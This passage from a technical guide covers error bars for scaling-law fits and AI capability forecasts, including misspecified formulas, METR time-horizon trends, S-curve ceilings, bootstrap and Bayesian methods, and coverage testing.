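The corrections for shared errors and noisy task lengths keep the original formula. If that formula has the wrong shape, the fit returns the curve of that shape that comes closest to the data.

A covariance matrix calculated from the fitted formula can't measure the risk that the true curve follows a different formula. Every entry of the Jacobian is a derivative of the fitted formula, so the covariance matrix covers only the ways the curve can move when that formula's parameters change.

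### Narrow intervals around a biased forecast

Suppose that in the five-run example the loss follows the formula up to 10³ units of compute, but then falls by an extra 0.01 with each further tenfold increase. Only the largest run shows the change, and its loss is just 0.01 lower than the formula predicts. The true loss at 10⁷ units is 1.968, but the fitted formula forecasts 1.997 on average. If the laboratory repeats every run and knows the noise, the results are:

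| Runs at each scale | Typical 95% interval at 10⁷ | Chance that the interval contains the truth | Chance that a 5% test detects the misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.971 to 2.024 | 42% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.989 to 2.006 | almost 0 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.995 to 2.000 | almost 0 | over 99% |

More data reduces the standard error but not the bias of 0.029. With ten runs at each scale, the interval will almost certainly miss the true value, and the test will probably not detect anything wrong.

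A sandwich covariance can allow for uneven noise or related runs when measuring how forecasts scatter around 1.997, but it does not measure the gap between 1.997 and 1.968.

A fit of the wrong shape may still estimate something useful. METR usually assumes a straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this gives numbers almost identical, after rescaling, to the general abilities estimated by their own more flexible model. The straight line therefore seems to rank AI models well, but if the true relation is curved, its output is not strictly a time horizon.

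### Other shapes for success curves

In March 2026, METR tested how much its time horizon estimates depend on using a logistic curve. One alternative gave all AI models the same slope, and another capped the probability of success at 99.5%. Others used S-shaped curves with thicker tails, minimized squared errors, or replaced the formula with local averages or splines (smooth curves built from joined pieces).

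A few failures on very short tasks flatten a fitted logistic curve, but they flatten a curve with thicker tails less. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the slope is 1, the logistic curve gives a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task. A Cauchy curve, which has very thick tails, gives 4.8% with the same settings, so such a failure affects its fit much less.

For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For each horizon the changes go mostly in one direction, which suggests a bias as well as extra uncertainty. Suppose an interval runs from half the estimate to twice it, and the right curve could put the horizon anywhere from the estimate down to two-thirds of it. Allowing for this would move the centre of the interval down by 18% but barely widen it.

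METR also compared the curves on held-out data, leaving out one task family at a time. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both measures of error. Local regression, a Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did similarly well, so the data rule out few of the shapes. Giving each AI model its own slope makes the fit more flexible, but the added noise in the predictions apparently outweighs the reduction in bias.

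Nguyen and Fithian use a bent difficulty curve that all the AI systems share. Two versions of it did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their held-out measures. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate spline for each system, but this did not beat the logistic, probably because each spline had too little data.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the horizons inside its intervals. This holds for Opus 4.6, the main example in its comparison, but that model's interval is very wide. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis moved some other horizons outside the published 95% intervals. Most of their improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is weaker evidence about the current frontier. They also warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than those in the suite.

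### Four growth trends that fit equally well

The formula matters more when someone extends the trend into the future. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends to results for models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Each describes how ability, on a scale similar to the logarithm of the time horizon, changes with release date. These are the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches two thresholds, with 95% intervals:

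| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizons) | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The quadratic trend gives a mean date of December 2029, well outside the linear trend's interval. Yet all four trends have nearly the same Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and results), and their leave-one-out scores differ by at most about six points.

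That near-tie is weak evidence about forecasting, because the statistical model also gives each AI its own deviation from the trend. When one result is left out, the model can still estimate that AI's ability from its other results, so the prediction hardly depends on the trend. Leaving out all results from the newest AIs would test forecasting more directly.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the trends probably wouldn't fit the earlier period. The researcher guessed that the linear trend and a power law slightly faster than linear would fit the whole range best. The analyst then refitted all four trends to the combined data, and their scores differed by only about three points. The older models add a visible kink that no single smooth trend follows well, so including them didn't settle the question.

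Estimates of present capability can depend on the formula too. METR originally gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, but the reanalysis puts it at 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. A statistician working with METR built another Bayesian model, whose 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in guessed task lengths as real variation in difficulty.

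### The ceiling of an S-curve

A common saturating curve is the logistic:

C = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth starts to slow. Long before t₀, the formula is approximately

C ≈ K e^(−r t₀) e^(rt)

The early data therefore determine r and the product K e^(−r t₀), but not K and t₀ separately. If capability doubles every four months, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 13 months later gives almost the same early curve.

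Take ten AI models released at equal intervals, each long enough for one early doubling, with a scatter of 0.3 in the natural logarithm of capability. The Jacobian method gives these results:

| Position of the newest model | Standard error of log K | 95% interval for K |
|---|---|---|
| 11% of the ceiling | 4.4 | a factor of over 5,000 either way |
| 50% of the ceiling | 0.79 | a factor of 4.7 either way |
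| 89% of the ceiling | 0.29 | a factor of 1.8 either way |

The linear approximation is unreliable in the top row, but the ceiling is clearly almost undetermined there. Even at the inflection point, capability is only a factor of two below its earlier exponential trend, and many individual time-horizon estimates have about that margin of error.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted this curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025 but gave no interval for that date. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

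That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in the horizons themselves. The S-curve was fitted to minimize those errors, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, a 20% error for a three-hour horizon counts 32,400 times as much as a 20% error for a one-minute horizon, so a few recent models almost entirely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

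They also fitted a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for base capabilities and one for reasoning. Its inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026, and it closely follows METR's exponential until about July 2026. Changing the formula moved the last inflection point by a year.

New measurements soon cast doubt on the single S-curve. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 138 minutes on the suite the researchers used, so the ceiling was under about five hours, or perhaps seven after adjusting for METR's later change of tasks. Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The interval for that estimate starts at 5.3 hours, so this result alone doesn't refute the curve, but by May METR was warning about measurements above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still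 described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the S-curve fit as its main example of calling a plateau too early. It also cites forecasts of solar power and birth rates that repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that didn't come. As a default for a trend that nobody understands, it proposes that the trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within t more years is

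t / (a + t)

This rule gives a trend that began in 2019 a 22% chance of ending within two years, but the result depends heavily on the start date. If AI progress entered a new phase with the first reasoning models in late 2024, the chance is roughly 50%. The essay's examples are also selected failures, and it acknowledges that airspeed records did level off. Its criticism of a precisely dated inflection point is stronger than its alternative forecast.

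### Tests of the formula

A plot of residuals against scale is the easiest check. Suppose someone fits the original five losses with a power law that has no floor, using a straight line in the logarithms. The line explains 90% of the variance, but the residuals from the smallest run to the largest are

0.055, −0.036, −0.050, −0.016, 0.046

Noise of 0.01 in the loss is only about 0.004 on this scale, and the signs show an obvious bend. The fit forecasts a loss of 1.50 at 10⁷ units, where the true value is 2.008. For the Chinchilla formula, it helps to plot the residuals against model size, dataset size and their ratio, because a pattern may show up in only one of the three plots. For pass-or-fail data, the equivalent is to group tasks by length and compare each group's success rate with the curve. In Nguyen and Fithian's plots of this kind, success rates are flat between 2 and 30 minutes,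 but the usual logistic curve does not flatten there.

Fitting the curve without the largest runs and then forecasting them is a better test for extrapolation. When fitted without the largest of the five runs, the power law with no floor forecasts a loss of 1.84 for that run, but the measured loss is 2.06. Its exponent also drifts, from 0.062 with the three smallest runs to 0.050 with four and 0.040 with all five. A steady drift much larger than the standard errors suggests that the formula has the wrong shape.

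Removing runs also takes away information, so a poor forecast doesn't always mean a bad formula. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers lower the compute cutoff for a set of fits. The forecasts get worse without the largest of the small runs and collapse as the cutoff falls further. A good forecast one step ahead may also fail to reveal a change that has just begun. In the example with the extra fall in loss after 10³ units, forecasting the largest run from the other four gives an error of 0.01, within its prediction error of 0.018.

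It helps to put several formulas through the same test. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, compared six formulas this way and included held-out points in every plot. Their own formula, which allows several smooth breaks, extrapolated considerably better than the others on their collection of tasks. They argue that adding relevant predictors never makes a forecast worse. This is true if the relationship is known exactly, but a fit must estimate the extra parameters from limited data, and METR's predictions improved when it removed some.

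### A forecast 300 times beyond the data

The most convincing test is a forecast published before the result exists. Open Athena published one for Delphi, a series of language models trained at increasing amounts of compute. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest run, which trained a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ operations. The forecast required 300 times less compute than the run.

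Stating a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss can make the forecast look better than it is. In the five-run example, the loss at 300 times the largest run's compute is 2.011, so a forecast of no improvement would be only about 2.5% too high. Delphi's forecast was probably a harder test, because with the Chinchilla exponents and the best division of compute, a 300-fold increase removes 58% of the loss above the floor.

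Marin, an open project for training language models, also published a loss forecast for a model with a different design, in which only 16 billion of 129 billion weights are active at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252. The actual loss was lower, which is good for the model but still counts as a forecasting error.

Predicting loss accurately doesn't ensure accurate predictions of test scores. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi models to forecast accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model scored 25.9%. A standard S-curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations underestimated this score by 13 percentage points, and raising the limit to 10²² only reduced the error to 12 points. The smaller models score close to zero, so their results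 reveal little about where the curve will rise.

The researchers then made the problems easier by giving the models varying amounts of help, and fitted one formula to both compute and help. Using models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the formula predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. This was a weaker test than the published loss forecasts because the largest Delphi model already existed, but it shows that a different kind of measurement can help when more runs of the same kind do not.

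### Adding the spread between formulas

If several formulas survive these tests, the forecast should include the disagreement between them. Give formula k a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let its forecast be mₖ with variance Vₖ. The combined variance is

Σ wₖVₖ + Σ wₖ(mₖ − m̄)²

where m̄ is the weighted average forecast. The first sum is the uncertainty within the formulas and the second is the spread between them.

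For the 125-year threshold, equal weights on the linear, power-law and quadratic trends give an average date of about December 2030. The standard deviation is about 0.9 years within the formulas and 1.1 years between them, or 1.4 years combined. The linear trend alone would give a standard deviation of 0.6 years. If the saturating trend gets a quarter of the weight, the forecast should include a roughly 25% chance that the threshold is never reached, because a finite standard deviation can't express that possibility.

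When the formulas fit the past equally well, the weights are mostly a matter of judgment. The combined interval also covers only the formulas that someone thought of. In January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, after the Opus 4.6 estimate, she wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

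## Choosing between the Jacobian, the bootstrap and Bayesian fitting

The Jacobian method needs a single fit, while a bootstrap repeats the fit hundreds or thousands of times. Bayesian fitting usually evaluates the curve thousands of times and also needs a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each parameter value before seeing the data. For a scaling law with five parameters, even the slowest of these methods takes far less compute than a training run, so the choice should depend mainly on the assumptions behind each method.

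| Method | Main assumptions | Typical cost | What it can reveal beyond the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Independent, equal errors and a curve that is nearly linear in its parameters | One fit | – |
| Residual bootstrap | Independent, equal errors | 1,000 refits | Lopsided uncertainty |
| Case bootstrap | Independent runs, with enough of them to resample | 1,000 refits | Effects of unequal noise and of single influential runs |
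| Parametric bootstrap | A stated noise distribution | 1,000 refits | Lopsided uncertainty under any noise the analyst can simulate |
| Bayesian fitting | A stated noise distribution and a prior | Thousands of curve evaluations | The whole set of plausible parameters, including separate regions |

All of these methods take the formula as given, so none of them protects a forecast against a curve of the wrong shape.

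### Residual, case and parametric bootstraps

The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs of every run fixed. It samples residuals with replacement, adds them to the fitted losses and refits the curve. This suits a planned grid of runs, because a laboratory that repeated the study would train the same model sizes and only the noise would change.

Residuals are smaller on average than the noise, so with five runs and three parameters, the residual bootstrap gives standard errors about √(2/5), or 63%, of the Jacobian ones. Multiplying the residuals by √(n/(n − p)) before resampling corrects this. The residual bootstrap also moves noise from one run to another, which is wrong if some runs are noisier. In the variant of the five-run example where the largest run has three times the noise of the others, even the corrected version would typically give a standard error of about 0.020 for α, when the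 true standard error is 0.024.

The case bootstrap resamples whole runs, so each loss stays with its own model size and noise level, but the grid of model sizes varies between resamples. If a laboratory resamples its five runs, about 10% of the resamples contain only one or two different runs and can't determine three parameters. Another 48% contain exactly three, so the curve can usually pass through all of them. About a third of the resamples leave out the largest run, which matters most for extrapolation. With hundreds of runs, these problems mostly disappear. If the laboratory trained several models at each setting, it can resample within each setting to keep the grid intact.

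The parametric bootstrap draws noise from a stated distribution, such as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and adds it to the fitted curve. It is the best of the three for a small planned grid if the laboratory has measured the noise separately. In the five-run example it would give nearly the same standard errors as the Jacobian, because the curve is close to linear at that noise level. With noise of 0.15, some simulated datasets would have no best-fitting floor, the same problem that appears in the profile likelihood. For pass-or-fail data, the simulation has to include the correlation between attempts at the same task, as the hierarchical bootstrap does.

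Failed refits belong in the results because discarding them usually removes the most extreme parameter values and makes the interval too narrow. The number of refits also matters, because with 1,500, only about 37 lie beyond each end of a 95% interval.

A bootstrap also can't measure uncertainty in something that every refit holds fixed. *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, which fits scaling laws to models trained on simulated faulty hardware, sets the loss floor at about 1.5 in all its fits. Its largest models had about a billion weights, and their losses were too far above the floor to determine it. The bootstrap bands therefore leave out uncertainty in the floor. According to the paper, this choice makes no qualitative difference within the range of its experiments. For larger models, it plots several possible curves based on different ways faults could change the floor.

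### Bootstraps with very few points

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of standard error. One of its exponents, β, describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. The paper estimates it with a straight line in the logarithms:

| Text collection | Points in the fit | Regression error | Bootstrap error |
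|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories) | 15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 6 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The two methods agree when the fit has 15 points and differ by about a quarter when it has six. The paper reports the larger value, which is the cautious choice, but six points are too few to tell which is more accurate. Much of the scatter may not be noise, because the correlations come from the whole training set and have a bump at a distance of about ten tokens that a power law doesn't fit.

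A second exponent, γ, describes how much easier the next token is to predict when more of the preceding text is available. It had even fewer usable points on WikiText, where only the first three had clearly converged. The paper calls a bootstrap on three points "essentially degenerate", since it can produce only four different slopes. Of the 27 equally likely resamples, three repeat a single point and give no slope, 18 give a line through two points, and six reproduce the original data. The paper kept the three-point estimate but took its error, 0.016, from a bootstrap on four points, and describes that error as uncertainty about the fitting range.

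The choice of points to fit can matter more than the resampling error. On TinyStories, the paper also fitted an exponent for how fast the loss falls with more data. Its 95% bootstrap interval was 0.177 to 0.195 with the first five points and 0.149 to 0.175 with the first 12. These intervals don't overlap, although the second fit includes all the points in the first. The fitted exponent changes as the range grows, and neither interval accounts for that change.

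### Bayesian fitting

Bayesian fitting combines the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The posterior is the resulting probability distribution over the parameters. A program usually draws samples from it. One way to do this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), and Epoch AI's current capability index uses a version of it. The program starts at one set of parameter values, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects it based on how much it changes the posterior probability. After enough steps, the accepted values appear in proportion to their probability. Computing the curve for each sampled set of parameters gives a range of forecasts without the delta method.

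The prior has the most effect where the data have the least. Take a combination of parameters with singular value d in the Jacobian, and suppose the prior for it is normal with a standard deviation of τ. If the curve is nearly linear, the posterior standard deviation is approximately

1 / √(d²/σ² + 1/τ²)

The weakest parameter combination in the five-run example has d = 0.42. With noise of 0.01 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, its posterior standard deviation is 0.023, and doubling the prior's width changes that by only 2%. With noise of 0.15, the posterior standard deviation is 0.096, almost the same as the prior's, and doubling the prior's width raises it to 0.17. Refitting with a wider prior is therefore a quick way to check whether an interval comes from the data.

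If d is zero, the posterior for that combination is the prior. In the invented example where every model trains on 20 tokens per weight, two pairs of coefficients predict identical losses. If the prior makes the pairs equally likely, they remain equally likely after any number of such runs. Bayesian software will still print a finite interval for each coefficient, so anyone who reports such an interval should also state the prior.

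Some software avoids sampling by centering a normal distribution on the best fit and taking its covariance matrix from the curvature there. This is the Laplace approximation, and with a weak prior it amounts to the Jacobian method. Drawing thousands of samples from the normal distribution doesn't make the approximation more accurate. For the refitted Chinchilla formula, about 5% of the draws for B would be negative, even though B can't be negative.

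### Priors learned from simulated curves

The prior can also cover the shape of the curve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on 1.6 million simulated scaling curves. Some curves simply fall, some fall in several stages, and some rise for a while before falling again. Given the first part of a real curve, the network predicts a distribution for the rest in a single pass, with no fitting.

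If the first part of a curve is flat, the loss may have reached its floor or may be about to drop, and the observations alone can't settle which. The network's answer then depends on its prior, which is set by how often each pattern occurred in its training curves. If a simulated curve was already falling in its observed part, the researchers included no further breaks in its continuation, because such breaks are too hard to predict. In one of their examples, a real curve fell and then turned upwards, and the network failed to predict the upturn.

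Lee and colleagues compared the network with MCMC fits of several formulas. They scored each method by the average log-likelihood of the later points, which is highest for forecasts that are both narrow and accurate. On 16 curves that fall, rise and fall again, the network scored 2.6, MCMC with a formula that allows such reversals scored 1.3, and MCMC with a power law and a floor scored −10.8. The power law can't rise, so its posterior gave the actual results almost no probability.

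Broadening the prior to include simulated curves with upward stretches raised the network's score on these reversing curves but slightly lowered it on the language tasks, where most curves are simpler. The score doesn't measure coverage, so a forecast can have a good average score even if its intervals are somewhat too narrow.

### Measured coverage

Published coverage tests of AI scaling methods are rare. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a statistical model that predicts benchmark scores from a few hidden skills. Each family of AI models starts at its own level in each skill, and the skills grow with model size and training data. The standard errors come from the curvature of the likelihood at the best fit.

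The researchers simulated data from their own statistical model 200 times in each of several settings, with 100 to 200 families, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true values. For the slopes, which describe how skills grow with scale, coverage was between 91% and 100%. Coverage was close to 95% for most other parameters, but fell to 72% for some of the weights that link skills to benchmarks and to 53% for one benchmark's intercept.

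Coverage for that intercept got worse with more data, falling from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. This can happen when an estimate has a bias that doesn't shrink as fast as its standard error. Cai and colleagues suggest that the more complex computation may be responsible. If so, the cause resembles the Chinchilla optimizer problem, and a better covariance formula wouldn't fix it.

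They also fitted smaller models and tested the resulting 95% prediction intervals on larger real models from the same families, such as a Qwen 2 model with 72 billion weights. Nearly all the intervals contained the measured score, but the paper gives no exact rate. Most of the width came from scatter in individual scores rather than parameter errors, so the intervals could have done well even if the parameter covariance had been much too small. The effect of parameter errors grows with distance from the data, so this result is weak evidence of how the intervals would perform far beyond it.

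Hu, Pan and colleagues' *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. The network predicts the last 80% of a training run from the first 20%. The range between its predicted 10th and 90th percentiles should contain 80% of the outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. This is a good result on real data, and the test runs included models of up to 12 billion weights, although the network was trained only on runs of models with up to 1 billion.

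But the longest forecast in this test covers a fivefold increase in training within a single run, and the network was given that run's early results. The test doesn't cover forecasts for a larger model that nobody has started training. The 77.6% also pools all the tasks, so ranges that are too wide on some tasks can offset ranges that are too narrow on others.

Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction, which widens or narrows intervals according to how far earlier forecasts missed on held-out data. Its coverage guarantee applies if the new cases resemble the held-out ones, but a model 100 times larger than any held-out model may not resemble them.

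### Testing one's own intervals

The kind of simulation that Chen and Jennrich ran can also measure the coverage of one's own intervals:

1. Fit the real data and treat the fitted parameters as the truth.
2. Simulate a new dataset with the same inputs, the same number of runs and realistic noise, including any shared errors.
3. Refit it with the same code, limits and penalties. Don't start the optimizer at the true values, because that would hide convergence problems.
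4. Calculate the interval for the forecast, as well as for the parameters.
5. Record whether the interval contains the truth and, if not, on which side it misses.
6. Repeat 1,000 times. If the true coverage is 95%, the measured value then has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 repetitions.
7. Repeat the whole test with other plausible parameters, and with data from a different formula.

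The test catches common mistakes. If someone fitted the five runs, estimated the noise from the residuals and used the multiplier 1.96 instead of 4.30, the simulation would show coverage of about 81%. If they used a residual bootstrap without correcting the residuals, coverage would be roughly 66%.

Step 7 matters most for long forecasts. The first six steps test the calculation but assume the formula is right. Step 7 simulates data from a second formula that fits the existing runs about equally well, which shows how often the forecast interval would miss if that second formula were true.

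### Choosing the next training run

A covariance matrix that is too rough for a published error bar may still be good enough to choose the next run, because the choice depends only on how the candidates rank. Let g be the derivatives of the forecast and j the Jacobian row for a candidate run. Adding that run lowers the variance of the forecast by about

(g' Cov j)² / (σ² + j' Cov j)

If the noise variance is wrong by some factor, Cov is wrong by the same factor. Every candidate's value then changes in the same proportion, and the ranking stays the same. For the five-run example and a forecast at 10⁷ units of compute, repeating one of the existing runs would have these effects:

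| Compute of the extra run | Reduction in forecast variance | Reduction in %, divided by compute^0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.9 |

The largest run is the most informative, but the run at 10 units offers the best value because it costs a thousandth as much. The last column uses the cost adjustment from *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, SL², chooses runs one at a time from a list of candidates. After each run, it refits the formula from 64 starting points and keeps several good fits, each with its own local covariance matrix. It favours runs that should reduce the forecast variance within each fit or the disagreement between fits.

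Li and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with 65 scaling formulas, using existing training runs and hiding each result until the method chose that run. Accuracy is R² on the most expensive runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. These are the averages over the eight tasks at the final budget:

| How the runs were chosen | Average R² |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 |
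| To shrink parameter uncertainty, one fit | 0.61 |
| To shrink forecast variance, one fit | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.79 |
| All available runs | 0.71 |

The final budget was 10% of the total training cost for six tasks and 50% for the other two. SL² matched or beat the fit to all runs on every task, but it was never more than 0.04 ahead of the simpler method that uses a single Jacobian to reduce forecast variance. A rough covariance matrix therefore captured most of the benefit, and targeting the forecast mattered more than keeping several fits.

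A subset can beat the full dataset only because the formulas are imperfect and cheap runs can pull a curve away from the trend at large scale. Choosing runs well doesn't fix a poor formula. SL² reached only 0.22 on the task of predicting loss from learning rate and batch size. Li and colleagues warn that the method may be less reliable if the trend changes abruptly beyond the pilot runs. They scored the accuracy of the forecasts but not their intervals, so a laboratory that chooses runs this way still needs to test its error bars. It should also keep a few runs for checking the formula.

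### Decision table

More than one row can apply to the same fit, and convergence comes first.

| Symptom | Check | Replacement method | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts end at different fits | Remaining step in standard errors; a second optimizer | Rescale the parameters and refit before computing any interval | Optimizer, number of starts and stopping rule |
| Few more runs than parameters | Degrees of freedom, n − p | t multiplier; repeat runs to measure the noise; parametric bootstrap | n, p and the source of the noise estimate |
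| Noise differs between runs | Residuals plotted against scale | Weighted fit if the noise levels are known; otherwise sandwich or case bootstrap | Assumed noise levels |
| Repeated attempts, related tasks or checkpoints | Correlation of residuals within groups | Clustered covariance or hierarchical bootstrap | Number of clusters as well as observations |
| Huge standard errors or correlations near ±1 | Singular values of the scaled Jacobian | Better-placed runs, a reduced formula, or a Bayesian fit with a stated prior | The combination that the data determine, and the effect of a wider prior |
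| Interval includes impossible values | Profile plot | Logarithmic scale, profile likelihood or parametric bootstrap | Both ends, or a one-sided bound |
| Date or ratio with an uncertain denominator | Denominator less than three standard errors from zero | Fieller's method | A lower bound if there is no upper limit |
| Patterned residuals or drifting exponents | Forecasts of held-out large runs | Several formulas, with the spread between them | Each formula's forecast and weight |
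| None of these | Coverage in simulation | Keep the Jacobian method | Full covariance matrix and measured coverage |
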